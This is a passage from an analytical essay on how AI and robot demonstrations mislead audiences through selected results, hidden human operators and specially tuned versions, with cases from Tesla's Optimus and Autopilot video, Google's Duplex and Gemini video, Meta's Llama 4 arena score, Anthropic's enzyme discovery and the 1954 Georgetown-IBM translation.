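A control group of 38 people also saw a stand-in for every hidden number, 70 for a low one and 130 for a high one. The other 74 people could work out the stand-ins, since a number that stayed hidden after a guess of "above 100" had to be 50, 70 or 90. The two groups therefore had the same information, but only the control group saw all of it on the screen.

In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Participants who guessed high saw only the first four, which average 130. The control group's mean estimate was 109.8, and the other group's was 119.4, about halfway from 110 to the 130 that someone who forgot the hidden numbers would give. Over all eight rounds, Enke put the error at 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 means fully correcting for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them.

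The average combines two quite different groups. Enke classified participants by the rule that fitted most of their answers, and about 60% of them either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. A showcase may likewise give some of its audience a fair impression and others a badly wrong one.

Participants who first completed six rounds with feedback on their results did no better afterwards, whereas Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback helps. The games were different, and Enke's participants may have needed more rounds. A much simpler measure, an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see, reduced the error by about half. Many participants had apparently not thought of the hidden numbers, even though they had just passed a quiz on the subject.

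In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found the same neglect in a game where people decided on investments after seeing how others' investments had turned out. The error got worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. If that carries over to trade fairs, visitors will be most misled where companies are best at choosing which projects to pursue.

It is uncertain how closely these games match a showcase. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and why, whereas visitors to a trade fair don't know how many attempts were left out or why. But visitors do know that the exhibitor wants to sell them something, which might put them on guard in a way that a computer does not. A journalist or host who asks on stage how many attempts came before this one gives the audience much the same reminder that halved the error in Bonn.

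### When the best result is more informative

An observer can sometimes learn more from selected results than from the same number of random ones. For example, an examiner might learn more about a student by letting them choose a favourite question from a larger batch than by picking one at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* that this depends on how the results vary. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the selected results are more informative, provided that the observer allows for the selection.

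Suppose the height of a robot's jumps follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. One random jump will typically miss the robot's average by about that much. The best of ten jumps will typically be about 15 centimetres above the average, and it varies by only about 6 centimetres because exceptionally high jumps are rare. An observer who knows that a jump was the best of ten can subtract 15 centimetres and estimate the average more accurately than from one random jump.

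The advantage disappears with other distributions. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues show that the best of several results is always worse evidence than a random one if the variation is exponential, meaning that very high results are more common. They also note that pass-or-fail results do not meet their condition for selection to help. Most demonstrations have results of this kind, such as whether a robot fills a cup or spills it.

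When results are pass-or-fail, the effect of hidden attempts depends on what the observer wants to know. Ten hidden attempts nearly erase the difference between a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time, because either would probably succeed at least once. But if engineers want to know whether a robot can do a somersault at all, extra attempts make the evidence stronger. Suppose a capable robot would land one somersault in 20. It would probably fail a single attempt, so one failure would show little. In 50 attempts, it would land at least one 92% of the time, and an incapable robot never would.

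Here too, the observer most needs to know the number of attempts. Di Tillio and colleagues found that people tend to make worse decisions when they are unsure how many results somebody chose from, although a selected result can sometimes still be better evidence than a random one.

### Falls that go viral

Viewers also select which demonstrations spread, and they favor failures. At Computex 2026, a computer trade show in Taipei, a humanoid robot called 4NE1, which used hardware from the chip maker Qualcomm, walked on stage, stood beside a Qualcomm executive and then collapsed. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) reports that it folded over backwards and that several people covered it up, struggled to carry it away and dropped it before they reached the door. The video spread only in late July, weeks after the show.

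Qualcomm said that the robot had carried out a "safe-collapse" sequence as designed and lowered itself to its knees to protect its surroundings. Even if that is true, the collapse could still count as a failure, because the robot was supposed to be standing next to a man giving a talk. A planned collapse does less damage than an uncontrolled fall, but viewers can't tell from the clip why the robot needed one.

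Videos of practice runs can also spread widely. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a viral video of a practice run in August 2026, before the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It shows a robot sprinting down the track, running into a padded wall and falling in a shower of sparks. Landymore couldn't independently confirm that the video was authentic. The robot had already passed the finish line when it crashed, so it completed the sprint but failed to stop. Few people would have shared the video if the robot had slowed down normally.

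Viral clips of robots falling make robots look less reliable than they are, just as edited promotional videos make them look more reliable, because both show selected moments. Suppose companies put robots on stage 1,000 times in a year and somebody posts every fall. If each appearance has a one in ten chance of ending in a fall, people are almost certain to see a clip of one. If the chance is one in 1,000, they still have a 63% chance of seeing one. Seeing such a clip is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the first case as in the second, whereas seeing a fall at a single randomly chosen appearance would be 100 times as likely.

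Unitree's H2-X robot was subject to both kinds of selection within two days. The company released a launch video on 21 October 2026. According to Guancha's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), a Chinese news report, the video shows the robot rolling over a car, denting car doors by kicking them, and getting up after dropping from a platform about 4 metres high. In staged rescue scenes, it blocks a man with a knife and lifts the front of a car so that people can free someone underneath. Kim (2026), in *유니트리 H2-X 공개*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, noted that Unitree had not disclosed how it achieved the movements.

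The next day, an H2-X gave a live kung fu performance at a conference in Hangzhou. It failed to land a side flip, fell, and lost part of one leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that some social media users thought a company should keep such errors to a minimum, while others considered them a natural part of progress. Unitree had not commented by 25 October.

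On the evening of the fall, the state news agency Xinhua published *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), a short item promoting the moves in the launch video and asking readers which impressed them most. It did not mention the fall. The car rescue from the launch video had meanwhile reached the trending list on the social network Weibo, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). Someone who followed only the story of the car rescue would have formed a very different view of the robot from someone who followed only the story of the fall.

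The fall was less selected than the video. Unitree chose the scenes in its video and could repeat each one until it worked, but it could not discard a failed flip in front of an audience. The robot was also new and already popular, so people would probably have shared a perfect landing too. If this was the only flip it attempted that day, the failure is seven times as probable with a robot that lands 30% of its flips as with one that lands 90%. That makes the fall stronger evidence than a success picked from ten attempts, although the more reliable robot would still fall in one performance out of ten. The fall is also weak evidence about whether the robot could lift a car.

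The fall did not seem to trouble investors. Unitree's share price rose by 20% on 23 October. The rise may have had other causes, but it weakens the argument that a public failure would hurt companies so badly that they stage live events only when they are confident. At the conference where the robot fell, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had warned that a model's ability to generate commands does not mean that a robot can carry them out accurately in the real world, according to Guancha.

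Records from ordinary commercial work would depend less on what companies and audiences like to share, but humanoid robots have done little such work so far. The research firm IDC, cited by Guancha, estimates that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 69% of them for research and education, performances and displays, or government data collection.

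## Human help behind the system

Treating a showcase as evidence of reliability assumes that the AI did the work, but often it did only part of it. For example, a robot can make ten good cups of coffee live, with no cuts or hidden attempts, while a person in the next room controls its arms. When people help, what we can infer about the AI from a success depends on what they did.

### Five kinds of human backstop

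A human backstop is a person who controls, corrects, checks or can replace a system while it runs. The table lists the kinds of backstop by how much of the work the person does, from most to least.

| What the person does | What a success shows about the AI | What it shows about the hardware | What it shows about the combined service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the robot's limbs from a distance (teleoperation) | Almost nothing, except for functions the person does not control, such as balance | The body is strong, quick and precise enough for the task | A trained operator can do the task through this machine |
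| Chooses the next action, which the robot carries out | It can perform the actions, but perhaps not choose them | The body can withstand the actions | Operator and machine together can do the task |
| Gives advice when the system asks | It can manage between requests, and it noticed when it needed help | The machine can do the whole task | The service works if somebody answers in time |
| Checks the results afterwards | Little, unless somebody counts the corrections | The sensors record enough for a person to find mistakes | Customers get correct results with this much checking |
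| Stands by to stop the system | As much as an unattended success would, if the person never stepped in | The machine can do the whole task | The service works with an attentive person present |

In robot boxing, people usually choose the actions. eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Wins Boxing Match Against Human* describes a 2025 tournament in China where operators guided humanoid robots in real time. Software helped the robots kick, punch and recover, while people supplied the strategy. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a student, Cui Yongliang, operated a Unitree robot in the 80-kilogram kickboxing class. According to Atlas News (2026), Cui thought the match had gone well but had not expected the robot to overheat in the last five seconds. A good match reflects Cui's tactics as well as the robot's balance, which is one reason some contests penalise remote control.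 The overheating is mainly evidence about the hardware, though another operator might have strained the motors less.

A system that requests human help has to detect when it needs it. If a self-driving car misreads a junction with high confidence, it won't request help, and the person who could have corrected it won't know that anything is wrong. A smooth ride with few requests can therefore come from a car that needs little help or from one that is bad at detecting when it does.

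If a human supervisor watches a run but never intervenes, the AI still succeeded on its own. If the supervisor does intervene, nobody can find out how the run would have ended otherwise. A nervous supervisor stops some runs that would have gone well, so the number of interventions is only a rough measure of the number of failures.

One showcase can involve several kinds of human help at once. Just Tech describes a robot race in which a humanoid finished an obstacle course with four engineers around it. Two steered it by keyboard and remote control, and two supported a frame that would catch it if it fell. Spectators in the hallway could see the engineers, but the camera operator kept only the robot in the shot.

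People can also script a robot's actions before a showcase. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), an article based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes autonomous and teleoperated robots from pre-programmed ones, which follow a fixed set of instructions. Dancing robots are often pre-programmed. A company can truthfully label such a dance "no teleoperation", even though a person chose every step beforehand.

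### Tesla's "We, Robot" event

In October 2024, Tesla held an event called "We, Robot" at the Warner Bros. studios near Los Angeles to unveil the Cybercab, a prototype robotaxi. At the party afterwards, the company's Optimus humanoid robots danced, chatted with guests, served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Optimus would mow lawns, fetch groceries and watch children, and would eventually cost between $20,000 and $30,000. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous*, he gave no indication that the robots were anything but fully autonomous.

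The human help came to light partly because a guest, the technology commentator Robert Scoble, asked one of the robots how much of it was AI. The voice answered that it couldn't disclose that, and when he pressed, it said "it might be some". Scoble posted that a human was assisting remotely. After talking to a Tesla engineer, he added that AI was running the robot when it walked.

Another robot told a guest outright, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) repeats that remark and cites a Los Angeles Times report that Tesla may have used operators because Musk made a late request to include the robots.

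Hubicki said that he and other roboticists could tell immediately from the robots' upper-body movements that people were controlling them. Each robot also had a different voice and answered at once, with gestures. But to stay balanced while walking, a robot has to make constant small corrections based on its position, and *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* argues that a remote operator did not have the feedback to make them. So software seems to have kept the robots on their feet while people moved their arms and spoke for them.

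Tesla apparently never said outright that the robots were autonomous, and the operators did not lie when guests asked them. But Tesla kept the operators out of sight and made no special effort to mention them. Guests at the party may not have been misled, since heise's *We, Robots*, citing The Verge, reports that they were unsurprised to learn of the remote control. People who saw only the videos had less information, and one wrote that the technology was "years ahead of any competition".

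*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* also defends the event. It argues that the robots achieved something by walking among people without falling over, and that fully autonomous robots would have been dangerous at a party because they are heavy and powerful. Both points are fair. If a person can pour a beer by remotely controlling a robot, the robot's hands are good enough for the task, and an engineer who wants an autonomous version can concentrate on the software.

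The defence doesn't address how far Tesla had got with autonomous control. According to Hubicki, that was the question that mattered most to investors and competitors, and a viewer who didn't know about the operators would have thought Tesla was years further ahead than it was. Musk has projected that Optimus could make up as much as 80% of Tesla's value. A robot that needs its own operator would be far less valuable, because every buyer would also have to pay for the operator's time.

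Tesla had already faced this criticism in January 2024, when it released a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed that a hand kept appearing at the edge of the picture, belonging to a person who was making the folding movements for the robot to copy. According to Gizmodo, that episode prompted Tesla's competitors to add the words "no teleoperation" to their videos. After "We, Robot", Tesla released a video with clearer labels, but it was filmed in a controlled setting, and Optimus did only some of what it had done at the party. Viewers also couldn't tell how many takes Tesla had needed.

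### The fall in Miami

In December 2025, Tesla showed its Optimus robots at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". One robot that was handing out bottles of water knocked some of them off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. People who saw the video online speculated that a remote operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset and that the robot had copied the movement. The cause of the fall is unknown. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reported the incident for Fortune.

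The gesture would make sense if an operator had removed a headset, but it could have other causes. Tesla has trained its robots with workers who wore headsets and motion-capture suits. If some of those recordings included workers taking their headsets off, a robot might have learned the movement and repeated it with nobody in control. A fault in the arms could also have produced a movement that only looked like a human gesture.

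Two months earlier, Musk had said that Optimus's movements in a martial arts video were "AI, not tele-operated". He also said that nobody was controlling the robot that performed kung fu at a film premiere. Even if both statements are true, they don't show whether someone was controlling Optimus in Miami, because a company can use an operator at one event and not at the next. The fall is evidence about the robot whoever was in control, because Optimus failed to stay upright, the one thing that software had apparently managed on its own at "We, Robot".

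### What an audience can notice

Observers of both events relied on visible or audible signs of an operator. Most such signs are weak evidence, because an autonomous robot could easily show them too.

| Sign | Why it seems to point to an operator | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without a pause | AI models need time to work out an answer | Speech models have become much faster |
| A stumble over a word | People make slips of the tongue | AI voices can imitate hesitation and breathing |
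| A different voice for each robot | Each operator may be speaking | A company can give each robot its own synthetic voice |
| Lifelike arm movements | Operators move as people do | A model that learns from operators' movements may move like them |
| Sure movement in a dark room | Cameras work badly in the dark | An operator who relies on the robot's cameras has the same problem |
| An evasive answer about AI | An employee may be keeping a secret | A company can instruct a chatbot not to answer |
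| A nearby employee with a controller | The employee may be steering | The controller may only stop the robot in an emergency |

In 2024, heise treated instant replies, a stumble over the word "autonomous" and sure movement in the dark as signs that people were controlling Optimus. The conclusion was right, but the same signs would be much less convincing today. Hubicki's judgement of the arm movements deserves more weight because he is an expert and other roboticists agreed with him. But nobody seems to have measured how often such expert judgements are right, and making them gets harder as robots learn from recordings of people.

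The hand in the shirt-folding video was much stronger evidence, because a person would have little obvious reason to stand beside an autonomous robot and make the same movements at the same time.

It was harder to tell whether people were controlling the humanoid robots at IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, in September 2026. IFA Berlin's *IFA 2026* (2026) advertised backflips on a runway and football between "autonomous machines". Issel (2026), in *Laundry, backflips and panda suits*, reported from the fair that one robot put clothes into a washing machine and closed it, but very slowly. Some of the runway robots looked unsteady after their performances, and a robotic dog fell over. These problems don't rule out a human operator, because teleoperated robots can also be slow and shaky.

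The Q1, a 50-centimetre-tall robot from PrimeBOT, had the clearest human help of any robot at IFA. According to BGR's *The 5 Best Humanoid Robots Of IFA 2026* (2026), executives often took it by the hand, walked it around and then sent it back to practise kung fu. Users can control the Q1 by voice, with an app or with a remote control, but BGR's reporter does not say which the company used at the fair, so it is unclear whether anyone was using the remote control during the kung fu.

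BGR also watched the K1, a robot from Booster Robotics, play football in a Lionel Messi shirt. It celebrated like a famous player even when it had kicked the ball away from the goal. The celebration apparently didn't depend on where the ball went, so a script or a person may have started it after each kick. The robot's kicks were strong and mostly accurate, but they don't show that it could detect a goal.

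It is even riskier to conclude that a robot is autonomous because there is no sign of an operator. The operator may be just out of the audience's view, as in the robot hug that Just Tech describes, or in another country. If the robot still works when disconnected from every network, it isn't relying on a distant operator. But failure wouldn't show that it had been, because its AI might run in a data centre.

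The simplest check is to ask the presenter, in public and in advance, who will control what. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* recommends labelling every video as autonomous or teleoperated and keeping operators in view at live events. Such labels may not change many viewers' impressions, since disclosure made little difference in Nakajima's survey of people who watched robot videos. They are more useful to buyers and journalists, who can hold the company to a specific statement.

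### Phone calls, shops and an app

When a company demonstrates software, the audience usually has no physical machine to watch, and may learn only long after the launch how much of the work people did. Google introduced Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls, at a conference in 2018. It played recordings of Duplex booking a haircut and speaking to a restaurant in a convincingly human voice. Google later acknowledged that people in call centres made some of the calls that users requested and took over others partway through.

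Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers take goods from the shelves and leave without going to a till. Cameras and sensors work out what each customer owes. In 2024, a news outlet reported that people had reviewed a large share of the purchases. Amazon disputed the figure and said that its reviewers mainly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of shopping visits. The disagreement matters because people who correct bills before customers receive them are part of the service, unlike those who label past video to train a model, which is ordinary development work.

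The company Nate promised that its app would complete users' purchases in online shops. In 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors that AI placed the orders when workers were placing them by hand.

Customers could have been equally satisfied in all three cases. The restaurant had a table for them, the bill was right and the parcel arrived. Their experience was evidence about the combined service, and would have been the same whether people did 5% of the work or all of it. Nate's investors, however, were supposed to be paying for automation. If the prosecutors are right, every order a worker completed made the app look better without providing any evidence about the AI.

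### When the backstop stays in ordinary service

A company may reply that a demonstration should include human help because people will also help with phone calls in everyday use. A diner who wants a table depends on the software and the call centre together, so a showcase that includes both is fair evidence about the service, provided that staffing, cost and the intervention rate are the same in the showcase and in everyday use.

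The skill of the people supporting a system matters as well as their number. Just Tech notes that people needed intensive training to operate the robots in live demonstrations at technology conferences. If an engineer who helped build a coffee robot controls it at a trade fair, its success doesn't show how well it would work with a new employee at the controls. Events can also have more helpers than ordinary service. The Paris 2024 Olympics, for example, had extra police.

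An exhibitor can afford to pay one operator per robot for a few days of publicity, but a café that did so would have to pay for the robot as well as a person's time. Gizmodo asks what the point of a household robot is if somebody has to control it remotely. Remote control could be worthwhile if the work is dangerous, if no local workers are available, or if the operator earns less than the person who would otherwise do the job. A buyer can judge this only if the seller discloses the remote control.

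The intervention rate, or how often people step in per task, hour or mile, can vary with the setting even if the staff are the same. An operator with little to do on a familiar stage may have far too much to do in a busy café. Any report of the rate at an event should therefore describe the conditions there.

Robotaxis are now the largest test of AI systems that rely on human help. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet of Waymo, a sister company of Google, at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. These rides had no driver in the car, but remote staff can help. According to Just Tech,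 Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in early 2026 that these staff, including people in the Philippines, step in when a car meets a situation it can't resolve alone.

The ride count is strong evidence that the combined service can operate on a large scale. Working out how many rides the software completed without help would also require the number of requests for help. The kind of help matters too, because a person who tells a stopped car which lane is open is only advising it, while one who steers it past an obstacle is driving.

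Staffing has to grow with the fleet. If each car needed one minute of human help per hour, a demonstration with ten cars would need ten minutes per hour, which one person could easily provide. With 4,000 cars on the road, about 67 people would be busy at any moment. If ordinary streets were harder than the demonstration route and each car needed five minutes per hour, that number would rise to about 333.

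Averages also don't show the worst moments. If a power cut switched off the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might need help within minutes, and each would have to wait until someone was free to help. A passenger on a demonstration ride couldn't learn how long that wait would be, even if the car requested help during the ride and someone answered immediately.

A good objection to counting the human backstop as part of the system is that doing so lets a company call almost any service an AI system, however much of the work people do. It can also hide those people from customers and from anyone trying to establish who was responsible for an accident. Just Tech raises this second concern about Waymo, whose safety officer testified weeks after one of its cars struck a child near a school.

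Companies could answer most of the objection by reporting both the share of all tasks that succeed and the share that succeed without human help. If a coffee service gets 98% of orders right but only 60% without help, a customer can rely on the first figure as long as the operators stay, but an investor who expects the company to dismiss them next year needs the second. Even the 60% may understate what the robot could do alone, because operators may have stepped in on some orders that it would have got right.

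### Who found the CRISPR-like enzymes?

Credit can be hard to divide even when a company publishes a detailed account of who did what. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes an array of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

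Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that they chose to search reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude agents then surveyed these enzymes across 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Yoon and colleagues, session transcripts show that Claude identified the new group by examining its DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats.

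Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's accounts of the work. According to the technical report, the search ran "without human intervention" for about 21.5 hours and ended with written reports for human reviewers. The scientists then directed the analysis, and Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the lab work. But in its announcement, Anthropic said that its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the lab work, which leaves out their direction of the analysis. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

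Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that the team had not published its findings but had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre was concerned that this information had helped to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 2026), Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

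This is a borderline case because the kind of human help varied by stage. People chose where the agents should look, the agents seem to have searched alone, and people then received the results and directed the analysis. The narrow claim that Claude noticed the repeats has the strongest support, since complete transcripts would let an outside biologist check it. There is weaker support for the claim that Claude made the discovery on its own.

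Even a short initial prompt could matter, because one sentence from an expert who knows which enzymes are promising can save an enormous amount of searching. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said of the enzymes, "Many of us know about these systems." His remark doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic knew about them, or that the prompt contained a hint. To check for a hint, outsiders could give the same prompt to biologists who don't know about the dispute and ask what it would lead them to look for.

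A laboratory that is thinking of using Claude may not care much who deserves the credit. Anthropic's announcement describes agents working with people at every step, so the scientists are part of the system it presents. The discovery is then some evidence of what such a laboratory could achieve, if it has scientists as skilled as Anthropic's six authors, can afford about 950 agent sessions and gives its agents as much direction as Anthropic's received. The strength of that evidence also depends on how many other searches Anthropic ran before this one succeeded.

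## Tuning, rehearsal and special versions

A system can complete a task at an event without human help and still differ from the one customers will use. The table lists six ways this happens, with a documented case of each. Some cases belong in more than one row.

| What the audience sees | Case | What a success can still show |
|---|---|---|
| A system fitted to the inputs on show | Georgetown-IBM translation, 1954 | The method works on those inputs and close variants |
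| A rehearsed route or script | Tesla's self-driving video, 2016 | The machine can complete that route at least once |
| A special build | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, 2025 | What the company can build |
| An edited recording | Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Some of the answers, but not how quickly or easily a user could get them |
| An unfinished feature | Apple's Siri presentation, 2024 | What the company intends to sell |
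| Another maker's product | Galgotias University's robot dog, 2026 | What the original maker can build |

### Fitting a system to known inputs

Suppose a company demonstrates a program that can only look up stored answers to 50 questions. It scores 100% on those questions and 0% on any others. If the presenter asks all 50, the formula for a clean run supports a claim of about 94% reliability. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure applies only to questions chosen the same way, and the presenter chose only stored questions.

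If users ask 1,000 questions equally often, and the stored 50 are among them, the program will answer 5% of what they ask. A visitor who asks one of the 1,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding a question it can't answer. Asking three at random raises that chance to 99.99%, so the audience would learn far more from those three than from the presenter's 50.

Few real systems are that crude. When engineers write rules for a set of examples, or train a model on them, the result usually handles some new inputs too. It is hard to guess how many from a demonstration that uses only the original examples.

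### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the Russian sentences onto cards, and the machine produced a translated sentence every six or seven seconds. IBM called the result "an unqualified success" in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954). Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had started the project, predicted that machines might be translating important subject areas in several languages in five years, or perhaps three.

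The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 whole words, stems and endings. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the dictionary contained only the vocabulary needed for the chosen sentences. Each entry had at most two English translations. Number codes on the entries determined which translation the program printed and whether it changed the word order.

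The stem *ugl-*, for example, could be translated as "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried a code for the second translation, so the program printed "angle" for *ugla*.

Other codes had little to do with grammar. The verb *yavlyayetsya* has many meanings, including "appears" and "is", but the dictionary listed only "appears" and "constitutes". The program chose between them by checking a code on the word just before the verb. The name Vladimir had the code for "appears", which gave the correct translation "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". With the same code, the program would also have started its translation of a sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director" with "Vladimir appears".

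The program did translate, in a limited way. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, accepts that it could have handled more chemistry sentences with the same patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", if somebody added the words. But he concludes that the researchers had designed the entries for the general sentences, which most impressed journalists, specifically for the event. None of the 60 sentences was a question, contained a negative or had a second clause.

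IBM disclosed much of this. In its press release, it gave the size of the dictionary and said that the six rules covered every word in every sentence. Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Newspapers reported both the 250-word dictionary and the forecasts.

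Readers could not judge how much harder a larger vocabulary would be. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. But a code on one word could change the translation of its neighbour, so each new word could cause errors when it appeared next to an old one. Going from 250 entries to 20,000 raises the number of possible ordered pairs of neighbours from 62,500 to 400 million.

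In 1956, Georgetown received a government grant for a full-scale project with more than 20 researchers. They studied the coding from the demonstration for a few months, then abandoned it. In 1966, ALPAC, a US government advisory committee, reviewed the whole field and noted that when Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

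ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences alongside recent output from four other systems and pointed out that the old ones were more readable. It called early results on selected text "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw in the report, because the later systems were translating texts they had not been prepared for. The demonstration, which had once made machine translation look nearly solved, now made twelve years of work look like a decline. After the report, substantial US funding for the field stopped for about 20 years.

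Even so, Hutchins points out that all work on machine translation before the demonstration had been theoretical, and that it was remarkable to get anything like a translation out of a computer of that period.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Elon Musk promoted the video by claiming that "Tesla drives itself".

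According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in 2022 about how the company made its self-driving video. The team had chosen the route beforehand and mapped it in three dimensions. Drivers took control during test runs, and a car hit a fence in Tesla's car park during an attempt to show that it could park itself. Zeus News reports that the team needed several takes to get a run in which nobody intervened.

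When a lawyer asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in the cars then on sale, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said its purpose was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". By his account, a car did complete the route, so the video is some evidence of what Tesla's engineers could do in 2016. But they had the map, several attempts and software that no customer had.

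These details took years to become public. The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route and that a car had crashed during filming. Elluswamy's testimony came out in January 2023. The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), a commentary on a court ruling that let some customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims.

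The video also came up in a lawsuit over the death of Naibel Benavides, whom a Tesla hit and killed in Florida in 2019 while its driver was using Autopilot. The judge mentioned the video in the opinion that sent the case to trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

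That verdict doesn't show that the video caused the crash. The driver had dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up, on a type of road where Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot. The main claims against Tesla were that Autopilot should not have switched on there and that it did too little to check whether drivers were paying attention.

A special version can mislead people even when nobody has rehearsed or edited anything. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena for its model Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Every vote for the experimental version may have been fair, but its score could still mislead people about the downloadable one. That would have been true even if Meta had tested only one version and so had no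 best score to pick.

### An edited video and an unfinished feature

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini seemed to chat with a person about what it could see. The person drew a duck, hid a ball under a cup and played rock, paper, scissors, and a voice commented immediately. Google's description of the video disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Google later confirmed that staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, which viewers could not have known from the video alone.

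In Google's video, the model seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the hand movements alone. In Google's blog post, the model received three pictures of the gestures together, with the prompt "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." This task is much easier, because somebody had already picked out the three relevant moments, put them side by side and told the model that the answer was a game.

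Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and outputs in Google's Gemini video were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. By 2025, people could hold spoken conversations with AI assistants about live video. So the video was a reasonable forecast but poor evidence of what Gemini could do when Google released the model.

Apple's case is different because the company says it filmed working software. In June 2024, it presented a version of Siri that could use information from a person's own messages and emails. In the recorded presentation, an Apple employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight details and gave her the arrival time. Apple then advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16, released that September.

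In March 2025, Apple postponed the features and withdrew an advertisement for them. Customers sued Apple for false advertising that month, and shareholders filed a separate lawsuit in June. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had shown real software but had not made it reliable enough to release. If he is right, Siri did find the flight, but it failed at such requests too often for Apple to release the feature.

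In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of AI models would be based on Gemini and would help power the more personal Siri. Even an honest recording from 2024 would therefore have been weak evidence about the eventual product, because Apple had changed the underlying model.

### The robot dog in New Delhi

In February 2026, Galgotias University had a stand at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. A representative showed a robot dog called Orion to a reporter from the state broadcaster and said the university's centre of excellence had developed it. People online soon recognised the dog as a Go2, which Unitree makes and sells. The organisers told the university to leave the exhibition. The university at first denied having claimed that it built the robot, then apologised and said its representative had been ill-informed.

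The robot dog satisfied the fourth premise better than most of the systems in this section. Anyone could buy the same model, so visitors who watched it walk got some evidence about a real product, though they were wrong about who had made it. The evidence was worthless to anyone who wanted to know whether the university could design a robot, such as a prospective student or a government agency that awards grants.

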